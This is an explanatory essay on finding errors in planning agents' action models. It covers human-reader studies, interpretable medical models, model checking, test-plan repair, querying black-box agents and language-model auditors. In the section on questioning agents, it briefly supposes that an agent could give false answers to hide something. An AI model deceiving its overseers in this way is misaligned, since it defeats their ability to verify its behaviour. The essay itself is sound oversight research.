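Much of the gap between the 65% overall and the 45% in the earlier experiment comes from the number of answer choices. If people either know the answer or pick one at random, 45% with three choices means they knew it about 18% of the time, and 65% with two choices means they knew it about 30% of the time. This correction is crude because people in the first experiment clearly did not guess evenly.

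The paths people drew may explain why the exercise failed. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the constraints well enough to construct examples, but three winning paths don't rule out a fourth that loses. Similarly, a reader who tests the damaged `pick-up` operator only on a plate, a cup and a bowl with nothing on them will approve it. One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases that fail, but did not test whether this works.

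The affirmation bias did not reappear in this experiment, where a specification's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that the two drawing groups needed three paths to approve a specification but only one to reject it, which may have offset people's readiness to approve. The experiment also collected far fewer answers. The bias is still a reasonable worry, given the evidence from Siu and colleagues and the older work on Z, but people do not always show it when reading specifications.

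How much of this applies to operators is debatable. The specifications were constraints on coordinates and time intervals, which are harder to read than `pick-up`. Hurley and colleagues avoided relational conditions, such as keeping a certain distance from the red players, because these would have made the task trivial. Preconditions in PDDL are relational, so a reader can often compare one directly with what the robot ought to check. Also, most participants were members of the public with an hour or less of practice, whereas an overseer could have years.

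On the other hand, the participants knew exactly what winning meant, whereas an overseer of a household robot has only a rough idea of everything that should not happen and has to judge operators that interact. Complexity made no significant difference in either experiment, so there is no good evidence that short specifications are safe to approve by reading. On balance, the experiments give strong reason to doubt claims that formal specifications are easy to check, but they don't support a confident prediction of what share of faulty operators a trained person would catch.

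### When the formula is on the screen

Neither of these experiments included an opaque model, so they can't show whether being able to read a model is better or worse than not being able to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, made that comparison in four experiments with 3,800 people. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. The simplest version used two features:

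predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

Another version used eight features. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, so that only the presentation of the advice differed between groups.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of the four presentations or to a group with no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow that output more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

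The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction, far too much. People in every group with a model priced this apartment higher than people without one. Those who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

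In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model. The researchers found no difference between the clear and the opaque model in how well people corrected the mistake. They suspected that in the earlier experiments, people busy with the formula had not noticed how odd the apartment was. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, warning half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when they had no warning, but the difference was no longer significant among those who were warned.

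Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the difference to information overload. Anchoring could also explain the early results. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed well, so they already had an inflated number in mind when they made their estimate. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the difference still appeared, which favours overload. But overload is still only inferred from seeing which changes to the experiment removed the difference.

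These participants were using a model rather than auditing it. They most resemble an overseer who approves the robot's plan for the evening with the operators displayed next to it. That person might study the preconditions of `pick-up` and pay less attention to the glass on the plate. The experiments suggest two simple remedies: having overseers write down what they expect before they see the model, and flagging unusual situations. They don't suggest hiding the model from people whose job is to look for its flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the coefficients that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartment to exploit this flaw. They say that a black-box model would have made such analysis harder.

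### Predicting an agent from its operators

Descriptions in the form of operators seem to help people predict what an agent will do. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) learned such descriptions by questioning an agent that plays a game resembling *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero has to defeat a monster, get a key and leave through a door. The learned model describes six capabilities, such as defeating the monster, each with preconditions and effects in terms an ordinary player would understand.

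Forty-three people read these six descriptions in English, while 41 read descriptions of the keys that control the hero. Both groups then answered the same five questions. For each, they saw two pictures of the game and chose which of five sequences would lead from the first to the second. People who had read the capability descriptions were faster on every question and got more answers right, though Verma and colleagues tested only the difference in speed for statistical significance.

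The comparison favoured the capabilities for a reason that has little to do with explicit models. A correct answer might take a few steps in capabilities but a dozen or more in keystrokes, which people had to trace square by square. Both groups also read plain if-then rules, so the experiment compares a high-level description with a low-level one. It still shows that untrained people can combine several operators and work out what they lead to, which they must be able to do before they can find errors in them.

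The same 43 people also matched each description with one of eight short summaries. Everyone matched the same four of the six descriptions correctly. But 9% mistook the description of going next to the door for going next to a wall, and 16% mistook picking up the key for breaking it. They saw only the preconditions and effects. An overseer normally sees an operator's name first, which would have prevented these mistakes but could have hidden a real error if the operator had actually broken the key.

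Nobody planted errors in these descriptions, so people did well by believing them. If the description of fighting the monster had lacked a condition, the readers who followed it most faithfully would have made the wrong prediction. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were also slow to correct it. Predicting what a model implies helps an overseer only if they compare the prediction with what would really happen.

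### The asthma rule

The best-known success for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned explicit rules, including that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

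Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was lower than average. But a program that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

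Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, the network had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have fixed that, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but it had no way to know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The team chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find and change the weight for asthma.

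Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a method that is both readable and accurate. It calculates the log-odds of death as a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fⱼ* depends on one feature, such as age, and appears as a graph, while each *fᵢⱼ* depends on a pair of features and appears as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can set this term to zero or redraw its graph without changing the others.

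They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The team in the 1990s hadn't recognized either problem, even though it had readable models. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) also listed a history of heart disease. The readers found dangerous errors that would have been hard to find in a neural network. But the list grew over time, and nobody planted errors or counted the misses, so the case provides no estimate of recall.

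Caruana also points out in the talk that the unedited pneumonia model is good for a health insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die under the care they actually get, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Whether a line is an error depends on what the model is for, which a reader can't tell from the line itself. The same applies to action models. Including `(clean ?x)` in the preconditions of `pick-up` does no harm if a robot only puts away clean dishes, but it stops a robot from clearing dirty dishes after dinner.

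That unnecessary precondition is the closest counterpart to the asthma rule, because both are visible lines in a model that conflict with what an informed reader already believes. People who know the domain have a fair chance of catching errors like these. The pneumonia case is better evidence on this point than the grid-game experiments, whose participants had no comparable knowledge.

A PDDL operator lists only the predicates it uses, so nothing in the text marks a missing `(clear ?x)`. The pneumonia model, by contrast, has a graph for each of its 46 features, so a feature that the model doesn't use would appear as a flat line, which a doctor could question. An editor could do the same for PDDL by listing every predicate that could apply to `pick-up` and marking `clear` as "not required". For the kitchen robot, which has eight relevant predicates, the list would take eight lines. None of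 the experiments above tested such a display.

Reading every line would also become unwieldy in a larger model. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, from nearly 4,000 features, and examined only the terms that mattered most for each of three patients. They recommend sorting the terms of large models by importance. In an action model, sorting could rank important lines too low. If only one plate in twenty has something on it, `clear` seldom affects whether the robot succeeds, so it would rank low despite mattering in those cases.

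### Reading plans instead of operators

Some researchers ask people to judge plans instead of reading operators. *Incremental Domain Model Acquisition with a Human in the Loop* (Lindsay and Petrick, 2022) starts with an empty action model and an expert who knows the domain but need not know PDDL. The program proposes a plan, and the expert says whether it would work and, if not, at which step it would fail. The program then treats the steps before the failure as a correct example and the whole plan as an incorrect one, and revises the model to fit both. If the program can't find a plan, the expert supplies one.

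Lindsay and Petrick expect experts to make mistakes when they type in their own plans, so the program treats those plans as only probably right. But it assumes that an expert's verdict on a plan the program has proposed is correct. That assumption is much stronger, and the experiments with temporal logic are a reason to test it.

Some evidence suggests that people judge single cases more accurately than whole specifications. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues in which people decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a temporal formula. Those participants were right more often than people who had to consider every plan. But they were students and researchers trained in logic, and they chose between two answers instead of three, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from judging a single case.

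Guan and colleagues combine the two approaches by having users review the operators in English, then giving them a second chance to find errors when the planner produces a plan. If a user suggests a plan that fails in the model, the system reports the unmet precondition and the operators used up to that point, so the user can inspect a few lines instead of the whole model. This works well for an unnecessary precondition such as `(clean ?x)`, because the system can report the line that blocked the plan.

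If `(clear ?x)` is missing, the model doesn't rule out the three-step plan that breaks the glass, so the user gets that plan. None of its steps mentions the glass, so to catch the error, the user has to remember what was on the plate or look at the state the model predicts after the first step.

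## Whether software and language models find the errors

Software can check an action model on thousands of cases, but it needs something to compare the model with. A parser compares the model's file with the rules of PDDL. Other tools need the overseer to supply a written safety rule, a second model that people trust, plans known to work or fail, or an agent that can answer questions. Language models can work from the file alone because they contain general knowledge about plates and grippers, but it is less clear how reliably they apply it.

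### Legal PDDL and correct PDDL

Liu and colleagues' rule-based syntax checker looks for errors such as a draft that uses a type called `cargo` without defining it, or one that contains `(gripper-free gripper1)` when the predicate also needs a robot. A program can find these errors with certainty because the file contradicts itself. Rules are less useful when a draft has two predicates with the same meaning, such as `tile-clear` and `tile-free`. If one operator makes `tile-clear` true and another requires `tile-free`, the planner treats them as unrelated. Liu and colleagues leave such duplicates to a language model.

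The `pick-up` operator without `(clear ?x)` is legal PDDL, so it passes all of these checks. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a successful parse guarantees little. Three language models each wrote action models for eight domains, 20 times per domain. A parser checked every operator and sent faulty ones back for correction, up to five times. Only 60 of the 480 runs produced a model that agreed with a reference model on every plan the researchers tried.

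### When the overseer can write a rule

An overseer who knows what must never happen can write it down and have a model checker search for a sequence of actions that breaks the rule. For the kitchen, the rule might be

G ¬(`holding plate` ∧ `stacked glass plate`)

where G means "at all times". In other words, the robot must never hold the plate while the glass is on it. With the damaged operator, one action is enough to break this rule, and the checker returns that action as a counterexample. The overseer doesn't have to know which operator is at fault, and the rule also covers operators that somebody adds later. But a person who thinks of this rule has already thought of the danger.

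Such a checker can also raise false alarms. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) points out that it may report a sequence of actions that breaks the rule but doesn't reach the agent's goal, which a planner would never return as a plan. The paper proposes including the goal in the check, so that every counterexample is a plan the agent could follow. If the check then finds no counterexample, that result holds only for that goal, and the overseer has to repeat the check when the agent gets a new goal.

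### When there is a model to compare with

If the overseer has a second model that is known to be right, software can compare the two without anybody listing the dangers. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that tries to prove that two action models can solve exactly the same problems, whatever objects those problems contain. It first uses a planner to find and remove redundant operators, which are those whose effects a sequence of other operators can reproduce. A constraint solver then looks for a way to match the predicates of one model with those of the other. The matching doesn't depend on names, so the tool can recognize a model even if all its predicates have been renamed. On a benchmark of 75 comparisons built from 13 competition domains, the tool took less than 43 seconds for each domain.

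The damaged kitchen model would not count as equivalent to the original. In the original, the robot can never hold the plate with the glass on top of it, but in the damaged model it can. A problem with that state as its goal is therefore solvable only in the damaged model.

If a model contains two operators with the same effects, the tool can confirm that two models are equivalent but cannot rule it out. It also requires both models to have the same number of atoms (predicates applied to variables), so it could not compare a model that includes `broken` with one that doesn't. The bigger obstacle is that an overseer with a trusted model would normally just give it to the robot rather than use it to check another model. The comparison makes more sense when people have audited a model and engineers then rewrite it to speed up planning, because the tool can show that the rewritten version still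 solves the same problems.

Oswald and colleagues use a rougher comparison that also indicates the kind of error. A planner produces up to 100 plans per problem from each model, and a plan validator called VAL tries each plan in the other model:

score = ½ × (share of the reference's plans that work in the draft + share of the draft's plans that work in the reference)

Suppose the damaged kitchen model produces ten plans, four of which fail in the reference because they lift a plate with something on it. All the reference's plans work in the damaged model, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 0.8. A low share of the draft's plans working in the reference suggests that the draft permits too much, while a low share of the reference's plans working in the draft suggests that it permits too little, as with the unnecessary precondition `(clean ?x)`.

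In the runs described above, the average score was between 44% and 54%, depending on the language model. Oswald and colleagues then used the reference to generate feedback. Some messages reported a correct plan that failed in the draft. Others reported that the draft's plans left out a landmark, a set of actions from which every correct plan includes at least one. Unstacking the glass is a landmark for moving the plate, so a three-step plan that skips it would show that the draft is wrong. Testing correct plans would not reveal this error, because a missing precondition does not make a correct plan fail. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 54% to between 64% and 68% with feedback on failed plans, and to about 71% with feedback on landmarks. The other two language models showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of feedback.

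### Repairing a model from test plans

People who can't supply a whole correct model may still know some plans that should work and some that shouldn't. Programmers debug code in a similar way, by writing tests that it must pass. Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, describe a program that takes a faulty action model and plans known to be valid, and finds the smallest set of edits that makes all the plans work. An edit removes a precondition, or adds or removes an effect. The program never adds a precondition, because that could only stop a plan from working. The search goes as follows:

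1. Run every test plan in the current model.
2. For a plan that fails, find the first action that isn't applicable and the precondition that it lacks. List every edit that could fix this, such as removing the precondition or adding the missing fact to the effects of an earlier action. At least one edit on the list has to be part of the repair.
3. Choose the smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every list so far.
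4. Apply these edits to the original model and run the tests again. If a plan still fails, add a new list and go back to step 3.

The set chosen in step 3 is called a minimal hitting set because it "hits" every list, meaning it contains at least one item from each. The program looks for the smallest repair because large repairs are too easy to find. For instance, any plan would pass if the program deleted the preconditions of every action in it and added the whole goal to the effects of the last one.

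The team planted errors in 38 domains to produce 5,460 pairs, each with a faulty model and a valid plan. The program processed all but one pair in less than half a second each. About 73% of its edits fixed a planted error, or 76% when it had several plans for each model.

However, tests consisting only of valid plans can't reveal the error that breaks the glass, because deleting a precondition, as in the damaged `pick-up` operator, never stops a valid plan from working. The newer method in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) has the same limit. It also searches for a minimal repair from an example problem and plan, and its repairs can remove a condition, remove an effect or add an effect, but they can't add a condition.

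*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) therefore added negative plans, which work in the faulty model but fail in reality. The user must identify the first action that fails in each negative plan. The new program, which can also add preconditions, looks for edits that make exactly that action inapplicable while all the valid plans still work.

### Two repairs that fit equally well

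Suppose the vocabulary of the kitchen model without `(clear ?x)` also includes `clean`, and the overseer writes two tests. In the negative test, a glass stands on a dirty plate, and the robot must not be able to pick up the plate. In the positive test, a clean glass stands by itself on the kitchen table, and the robot must be able to pick up the glass and take it to the side table.

The damaged model passes the positive test and fails the negative one. Since the forbidden action comes first in its plan, the program can't change the effects of an earlier action and has to add a precondition to `pick-up`. Leaving aside `stacked`, six additions would block the action:

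| Added precondition | Dirty plate under a glass (must fail) | Clean glass by itself (must work) |
|---|---|---|
| `(clear ?x)` | fails | works |
| `(clean ?x)` | fails | works |
| `(holding ?x)` | fails | fails |
| `(not (robot-at ?t))` | fails | fails |
| `(not (on ?x ?t))` | fails | fails |
| `(not (hand-empty))` | fails | fails |

The first two each pass both tests with one edit. The program has no criterion for choosing between them, so it returns whichever its solver finds. If it returns `(clean ?x)`, the repaired model will pass both tests but have two errors instead of one, because the robot will still lift a clean plate from under a glass and will no longer pick up dirty dishes.

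A third test, requiring that the robot be able to pick up a dirty plate with nothing on it, would leave `(clear ?x)` as the only candidate. But the overseer has to think of this test, and the program doesn't report that another test is needed unless its designers have it list all the smallest repairs.

Listing the possible repairs would help a human overseer too. When a condition is missing from an operator, the reader has no wrong line to object to, but the question "should `pick-up` require a clear item or a clean one?" includes the missing condition. Siu and colleagues also recommended having people choose between two versions, to counter their readiness to approve. Still, Lin and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone who doesn't know where the errors are can say which repair they prefer but can't establish that it is correct.

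### What the tests leave behind

The 2025 experiments included three models into which the researchers had manually introduced errors. In the first, they removed `clear` from three operators of the block-stacking domain, including the one for picking up a block. The older program, which was given only valid plans, found none of these errors, while the new one, which was also given negative plans, found all of them. The results were the same for the second model, from which the researchers removed the condition that a robot's gripper be free. In the third, they removed some mentions of an empty hand, and recall was 30% with the older program and 100% with the new one.

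The researchers also planted random errors in 15 competition domains. They picked a fifth of the operators and made each too permissive, for example by deleting a precondition. They then picked a fifth again and made each too strict. Averaging the published results over the domains gives the following:

| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans only | 70% | 26% |
| Valid and negative plans | 67% | 44% |

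Negative plans helped considerably, but the repaired models still contained more than half of the planted errors on average, even though they passed every test. Some errors don't affect any of the test plans. For others, a smaller repair than the correct one also passes the tests, as in the example with `(clean ?x)`.

The tests were also better than most overseers could write. Lin and colleagues obtained them by having a planner search for plans that work in the damaged model but not in the original, or the reverse. An overseer without the original model has to invent negative plans or wait for plans to fail. The researchers suggest robotics as a natural use, because software can often determine, before the robot tries, that its arm can't reach an object. To produce a negative plan for lifting the plate, such software would have to simulate the glass as well as the arm. Otherwise, the overseer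 may not learn that the plan fails until a glass breaks.

### Questioning the agent

Sometimes the agent is a black box, so the overseer has no written model to repair. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, give the example of someone who wonders whether a grocery-delivery robot can do its job. With a human courier, that person could ask whether it is all right to carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and would worry if the answer in summer was "yes". The paper's program asks the robot similar questions and builds an action model from the answers.

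The user supplies the predicates, each with a definition that a program can evaluate, and the agent supplies a list of its actions. Even so, the number of possible models is enormous. Two actions and five facts already allow 7¹⁰ models, or about 280 million. The program narrows them down one line at a time:

1. It takes one possible line, such as `clear` in the preconditions of `pick-up`. The action might require that the item be clear, require that it not be clear, or not depend on it. The program writes a candidate model for each case.
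2. For two of these candidates, it uses a planner to find a starting state and a short plan on which they disagree.
3. It asks the agent how many steps of the plan it can carry out from that state, and what the final state is. The agent answers by running the plan in a simulator.
4. It discards any candidate that the answer refutes, and moves on to the next line.

To test `clear`, one could ask what happens if the robot tries to pick up a plate with a glass on it. The robot can carry out zero steps if `pick-up` requires a clear item, and one step if it doesn't. Questions about effects often need a longer plan. In Verma and colleagues' example, the plan is to load the same package into a truck twice. The agent reports that it completed only the first step, which rules out any candidate model in which the package is still on the ground after loading.

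The candidates are incomplete models, so discarding one also eliminates every complete model that extends it. If the agent can't carry out the plan at all, perhaps because of a precondition the program hasn't reached yet, the answer may not refute either candidate. The program then looks for a state in which the action works and tests individual facts from there.

Verma and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with models that are functionally equivalent to the agent's. They tested it on ten competition domains. It needed 17 questions for the smallest, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, 48 for block stacking and 535 for Freecell, a card game. It also recovered the correct models of two agents that showed their states only as pictures, after the researchers wrote a classifier for each predicate. FAMA, a program that learns from recorded traces, sometimes came close to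 the right model sooner, but its accuracy fluctuated, so a user couldn't tell when to stop.

All this assumes that the agent answers correctly. A single false answer can make the program permanently discard the true model. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every answer was right would be about 62% for the 48 answers about block stacking and less than 1% for the 535 about Freecell. An agent could also give false answers to hide something. Verma and colleagues rely on the simulator to keep the answers correct, and acknowledge that mistakes in the simulator would carry over into the learned model.

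The learned model also depends on what answers the questions. If a simulator does, the model describes the simulated kitchen. If the simulator lets a glass stay upright on a tilting plate, the model will lack `(clear ?x)`, and no further questions will reveal the omission. If the agent answers from its own internal predictions, which Verma and colleagues mention as a possible extension, the model describes what the agent expects, including its mistakes. An overseer could look for those mistakes by putting the same questions to the agent and to a good simulator and examining the differences, provided that the vocabulary can express them.

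### Language models as auditors

The checks described so far rely only on the knowledge of kitchens that somebody gives them. A language model might not need a rule, a reference model or a test plan to detect that `pick-up` should require a clear item.

Early results were poor. In a preliminary experiment for their benchmark, published in early 2025, Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write action models from descriptions. Human annotators and a language model separately judged whether each action model contained errors of meaning. The prompt included examples of such errors, such as an operator that unlocks a door without requiring a key. The language model's verdict was right 55% of the time, with 56% precision and 45% recall.

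An auditor would get these scores if it examined 40 models, 20 of them faulty, and flagged 16, of which nine really were faulty. Tossing a coin would do almost as well. Hu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa (κ) between the language model and the human annotators was 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the example with 40 models, agreement is 55% and chance alone would produce 50%, so κ = (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10.

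Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher published much better results in August 2026. They used 12 of the 15 domains with planted errors from the 2025 repair experiments. A language model had to propose edits to the damaged file, and in one of the two versions of the task it was also given the test plans. The table gives averages over the domains, with F1 computed for each domain before averaging.

| Method | Sees the tests | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tests passed |
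|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search | yes | .69 | .41 | .49 | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | no | .48 | .38 | .38 | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | no | .56 | .58 | .53 | 50% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026) | no | .93 | .83 | .87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026) | yes | .94 | .76 | .82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | yes | .85 | .83 | .82 | 92% |

GLM 5.2 found about twice as many of the planted errors as the symbolic search (the hitting-set program with both kinds of test plan), without seeing any tests, and 93% of its proposed edits were right. Newer language models also did much better than older ones. GPT-4o is the only closed model in the comparison, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better still. Each language model had only one run per domain, though, so small differences between the scores mean little.

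An overseer could reasonably ask GLM 5.2 for a list of suspicious lines, but shouldn't let it repair a model unsupervised. After its edits, the models passed an average of 82% of their tests, and only 6% on one domain, Thoughtful. One mistake can cause many failures. If a language model fixes nine errors out of ten but leaves an impossible precondition on `go`, nearly every plan for the kitchen robot fails, because nearly all of them include driving somewhere. The symbolic search continues until the model passes every test it was given, so it can't leave an error that makes any of those tests fail.

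Showing the tests to the language models didn't solve the problem. GLM 5.2 found fewer of the errors with the tests than without them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that working through many long plans at once may be too much for a language model. Some prompts also exceeded what the models could read. With the tests, the best pass rate was 92%, and it again fell to 6% on Thoughtful.

The two approaches fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. In the kitchen example, the symbolic program could find that only `(clear ?x)` and `(clean ?x)` pass both tests, and a language model could choose between them based on what happens to a glass on a lifted plate. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose such a combination but haven't built it yet. It would depend on the predicates having meaningful names, which is also why they left out a domain whose names are deliberately misleading.

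### Planted errors and natural ones

The chance-level and 87% results for language models come from different tasks. Hu and colleagues asked for one verdict on a whole model, which might be correct. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher told the language model that the file was flawed and asked for specific edits, so their results don't show how often it would raise false alarms about a correct model. The standards also differ, because Hu and colleagues compared the verdicts with the judgment of human annotators, whereas Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher knew exactly which lines the experimenters had changed.

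Part of the improvement is probably real progress, since GPT-4o, which dates from about the same time as the auditor in the earlier test, also did badly on the planted errors. But the errors in the earlier test were mistakes that a language model had made while trying to write a correct model, whereas those in the later test were random changes that a program had made to models written by experts. There are several reasons to think that such changes are easier to spot.

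A random change leaves the rest of the file intact. If a program deletes `(clear ?x)` from `pick-up`, the other operators still track which items are clear, so an auditor can notice the mismatch. A language model's misunderstanding tends to affect several operators in the same way. GPT-4's operators for stacking and unstacking, for example, had the same gap, so they didn't contradict each other. Random additions can also be absurd, such as an effect unrelated to the action, while a language model's own mistakes usually sound plausible.

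The later test also used well-known competition domains. As Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge, the language models may have seen the original files during training and remembered the missing lines. They could not do this for a new model of somebody's kitchen, which has no original. Each planted error changed one line and used an existing predicate, so the test did not cover errors like the missing `broken` predicate.

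Some planted errors may be harder than natural ones, because a randomly deleted precondition can be an arbitrary convention that nobody could guess from the names. The two studies don't show which kind is harder to find overall, because neither tested the same auditor on both. Natural errors matter more to an overseer, because a language model is likely to have written many of the operators.

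## Rules and effects missing from the model

Most of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in language models' operators were missing preconditions and effects. An overseer reading the model has no line to object to, and a test reveals the omission only if it reaches a state where the missing line would make a difference. For example, a `pick-up` operator without the precondition `(clear ?x)` passes every test on plates with nothing on them. Many wrong lines show up much sooner. If `pick-up` listed the gripper as empty after lifting something, the first test would contradict it.

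### Why planners run into missing rules

Even if only one plate in twenty has something on it, planning can make the missing precondition spoil far more than one plan in twenty. Deleting a precondition leaves every correct plan available and adds some incorrect ones. The shortest plan in the damaged model is therefore never longer than the shortest correct plan, and whenever it is shorter, it is incorrect.

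The planner may also create the dangerous situation itself. If the model penalizes driving more than lifting, and the robot can also stack items, the best plan in the damaged model for moving a glass and an empty plate is to put the glass on the plate and carry both in one trip. Stacked plates would then be much more common in the robot's plans than they were in the kitchen. Missing penalties also create false shortcuts, because the planner underestimates a route's total penalty.

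A missing effect can make a model too permissive or too restrictive. Without the effect `(not (hand-empty))`, the planner finds a plan that is too short. If washing never makes anything clean in the model, the planner can't find plans that need clean objects. But a predicate that is missing altogether is missing from the preconditions as well as the effects, and *Domain Concretization from Examples* points out that this can only make the model less constrained.

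*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a cart on a straight track with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. A model that lacks the wall but is otherwise exact predicts that the cart will coast through. The planner therefore drives the cart into the wall and keeps it there in every episode, losing nearly all of the attainable reward. Random tests of the model had rarely reached the wall, and only about 2% of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region where those tests were provably informative.

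Neural world models have the same problem. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a neural model of a robot arm learned to rely on the false prediction that a grasp which misses a cube still attaches the cube to the arm. A better search would not have helped. Retraining the model on the planner's failed attempts raised success on the harder tasks from 83% to 89% with one neural model and from 67% to 85% with another. This remedy is sensible if failed attempts have minor consequences, as they do in a simulator.

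### A board game with one missing rule

A month before the cart experiments, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much a single omission from the model hurts play in a board game. As in the work of Lehrach and colleagues, a language model writes a world model as code. In this study it works from the game's rules and about 40 recorded games between random players, and it corrects the code until it reproduces every recorded transition. A planner then uses the accepted program to look ahead, while a referee applies the real rules.

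The game was a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board, won by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. Random players usually lose a general long before then, so the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Competent players reached the limit far more often, in 43% of games by one measurement and 28% by another.

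To isolate the effect of the tiebreak, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a program that left out this rule but was otherwise exact. The program passes the test whenever the sample contains no game decided by the tiebreak, and it is correct for at least 98% of the states that come up in the planner's games. An agent using it played 2,400 games against an opponent with the full rules and scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides had the full rules, the score was 49.5%, so leaving out the tiebreak lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points.

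Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak, and nine of them reproduced all their recorded games. These nine averaged 34.5%, against a baseline of 49.9%, probably because they had other flaws. None of their recordings included a game that the tiebreak decided. In the ten runs whose recordings did include one, every program failed to reproduce all its recorded games.

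Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it is rare in random play but important in competent play, and had trouble finding such rules elsewhere. In Connect Four, every candidate rule that mattered much also came up in at least 12% of random games, so a modest sample would catch its omission. When the written rules were complete, models of small games that passed the test were also correct. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable states found no error that could affect a planner. Omissions are most dangerous where the agent behaves differently from whoever produced the test data. This probably applies to household robots, because random arm movements seldom lift a stacked plate, while a robot that clears tables has reason to lift one every evening.

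### How many tests it takes

Suppose a random play-through involves the missing rule with probability *r*, which Aguilar Martín calls its rarity (so a small number means a rare rule). A play-through misses the rule with probability 1 − *r*, and *N* independent play-throughs all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. In that case the test accepts the faulty program, and the agent pays the play cost. The expected loss is therefore

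danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

With the play cost of 0.091, this gives:

| Rarity | Play-throughs | Chance that all miss the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 2.5% | 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | 0.082 |

A hundred random games are a reasonable safeguard against omitting the tiebreak. For a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games, a thousand games barely help, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000. Only new games count towards *N*, because rerunning a corrected program on the same recordings adds no information about rules that don't come up in them.

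The table assumes that omitting a rarer rule does just as much harm. Aguilar Martín checked this by moving the limit at which the tiebreak applies. As the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games stayed between 18% and 28%. The omission became much harder to detect, but it could still harm the agent's play about as often. The formula also assumes that a language model writes down every rule its sample reveals. If the model misses some of these rules, the true danger is higher.

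A missing branch in a program is particularly hard to hit by random testing. The cart study compares programs with smooth models, in which a small change in the input can change the prediction only so much. If two such models differ by η at one point, and neither changes faster than *L* per unit of distance, they must differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

(η − ε) / 2*L*

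With η = 1, ε = 0.1 and *L* = 2, this distance is 0.225, so the error must cover a region that a test might hit. But a program without the if-statement for a wall can be exactly right up to the wall and completely wrong beyond it. Similarly, a PDDL operator that is missing a condition can be right about every state except those in which that condition is false.

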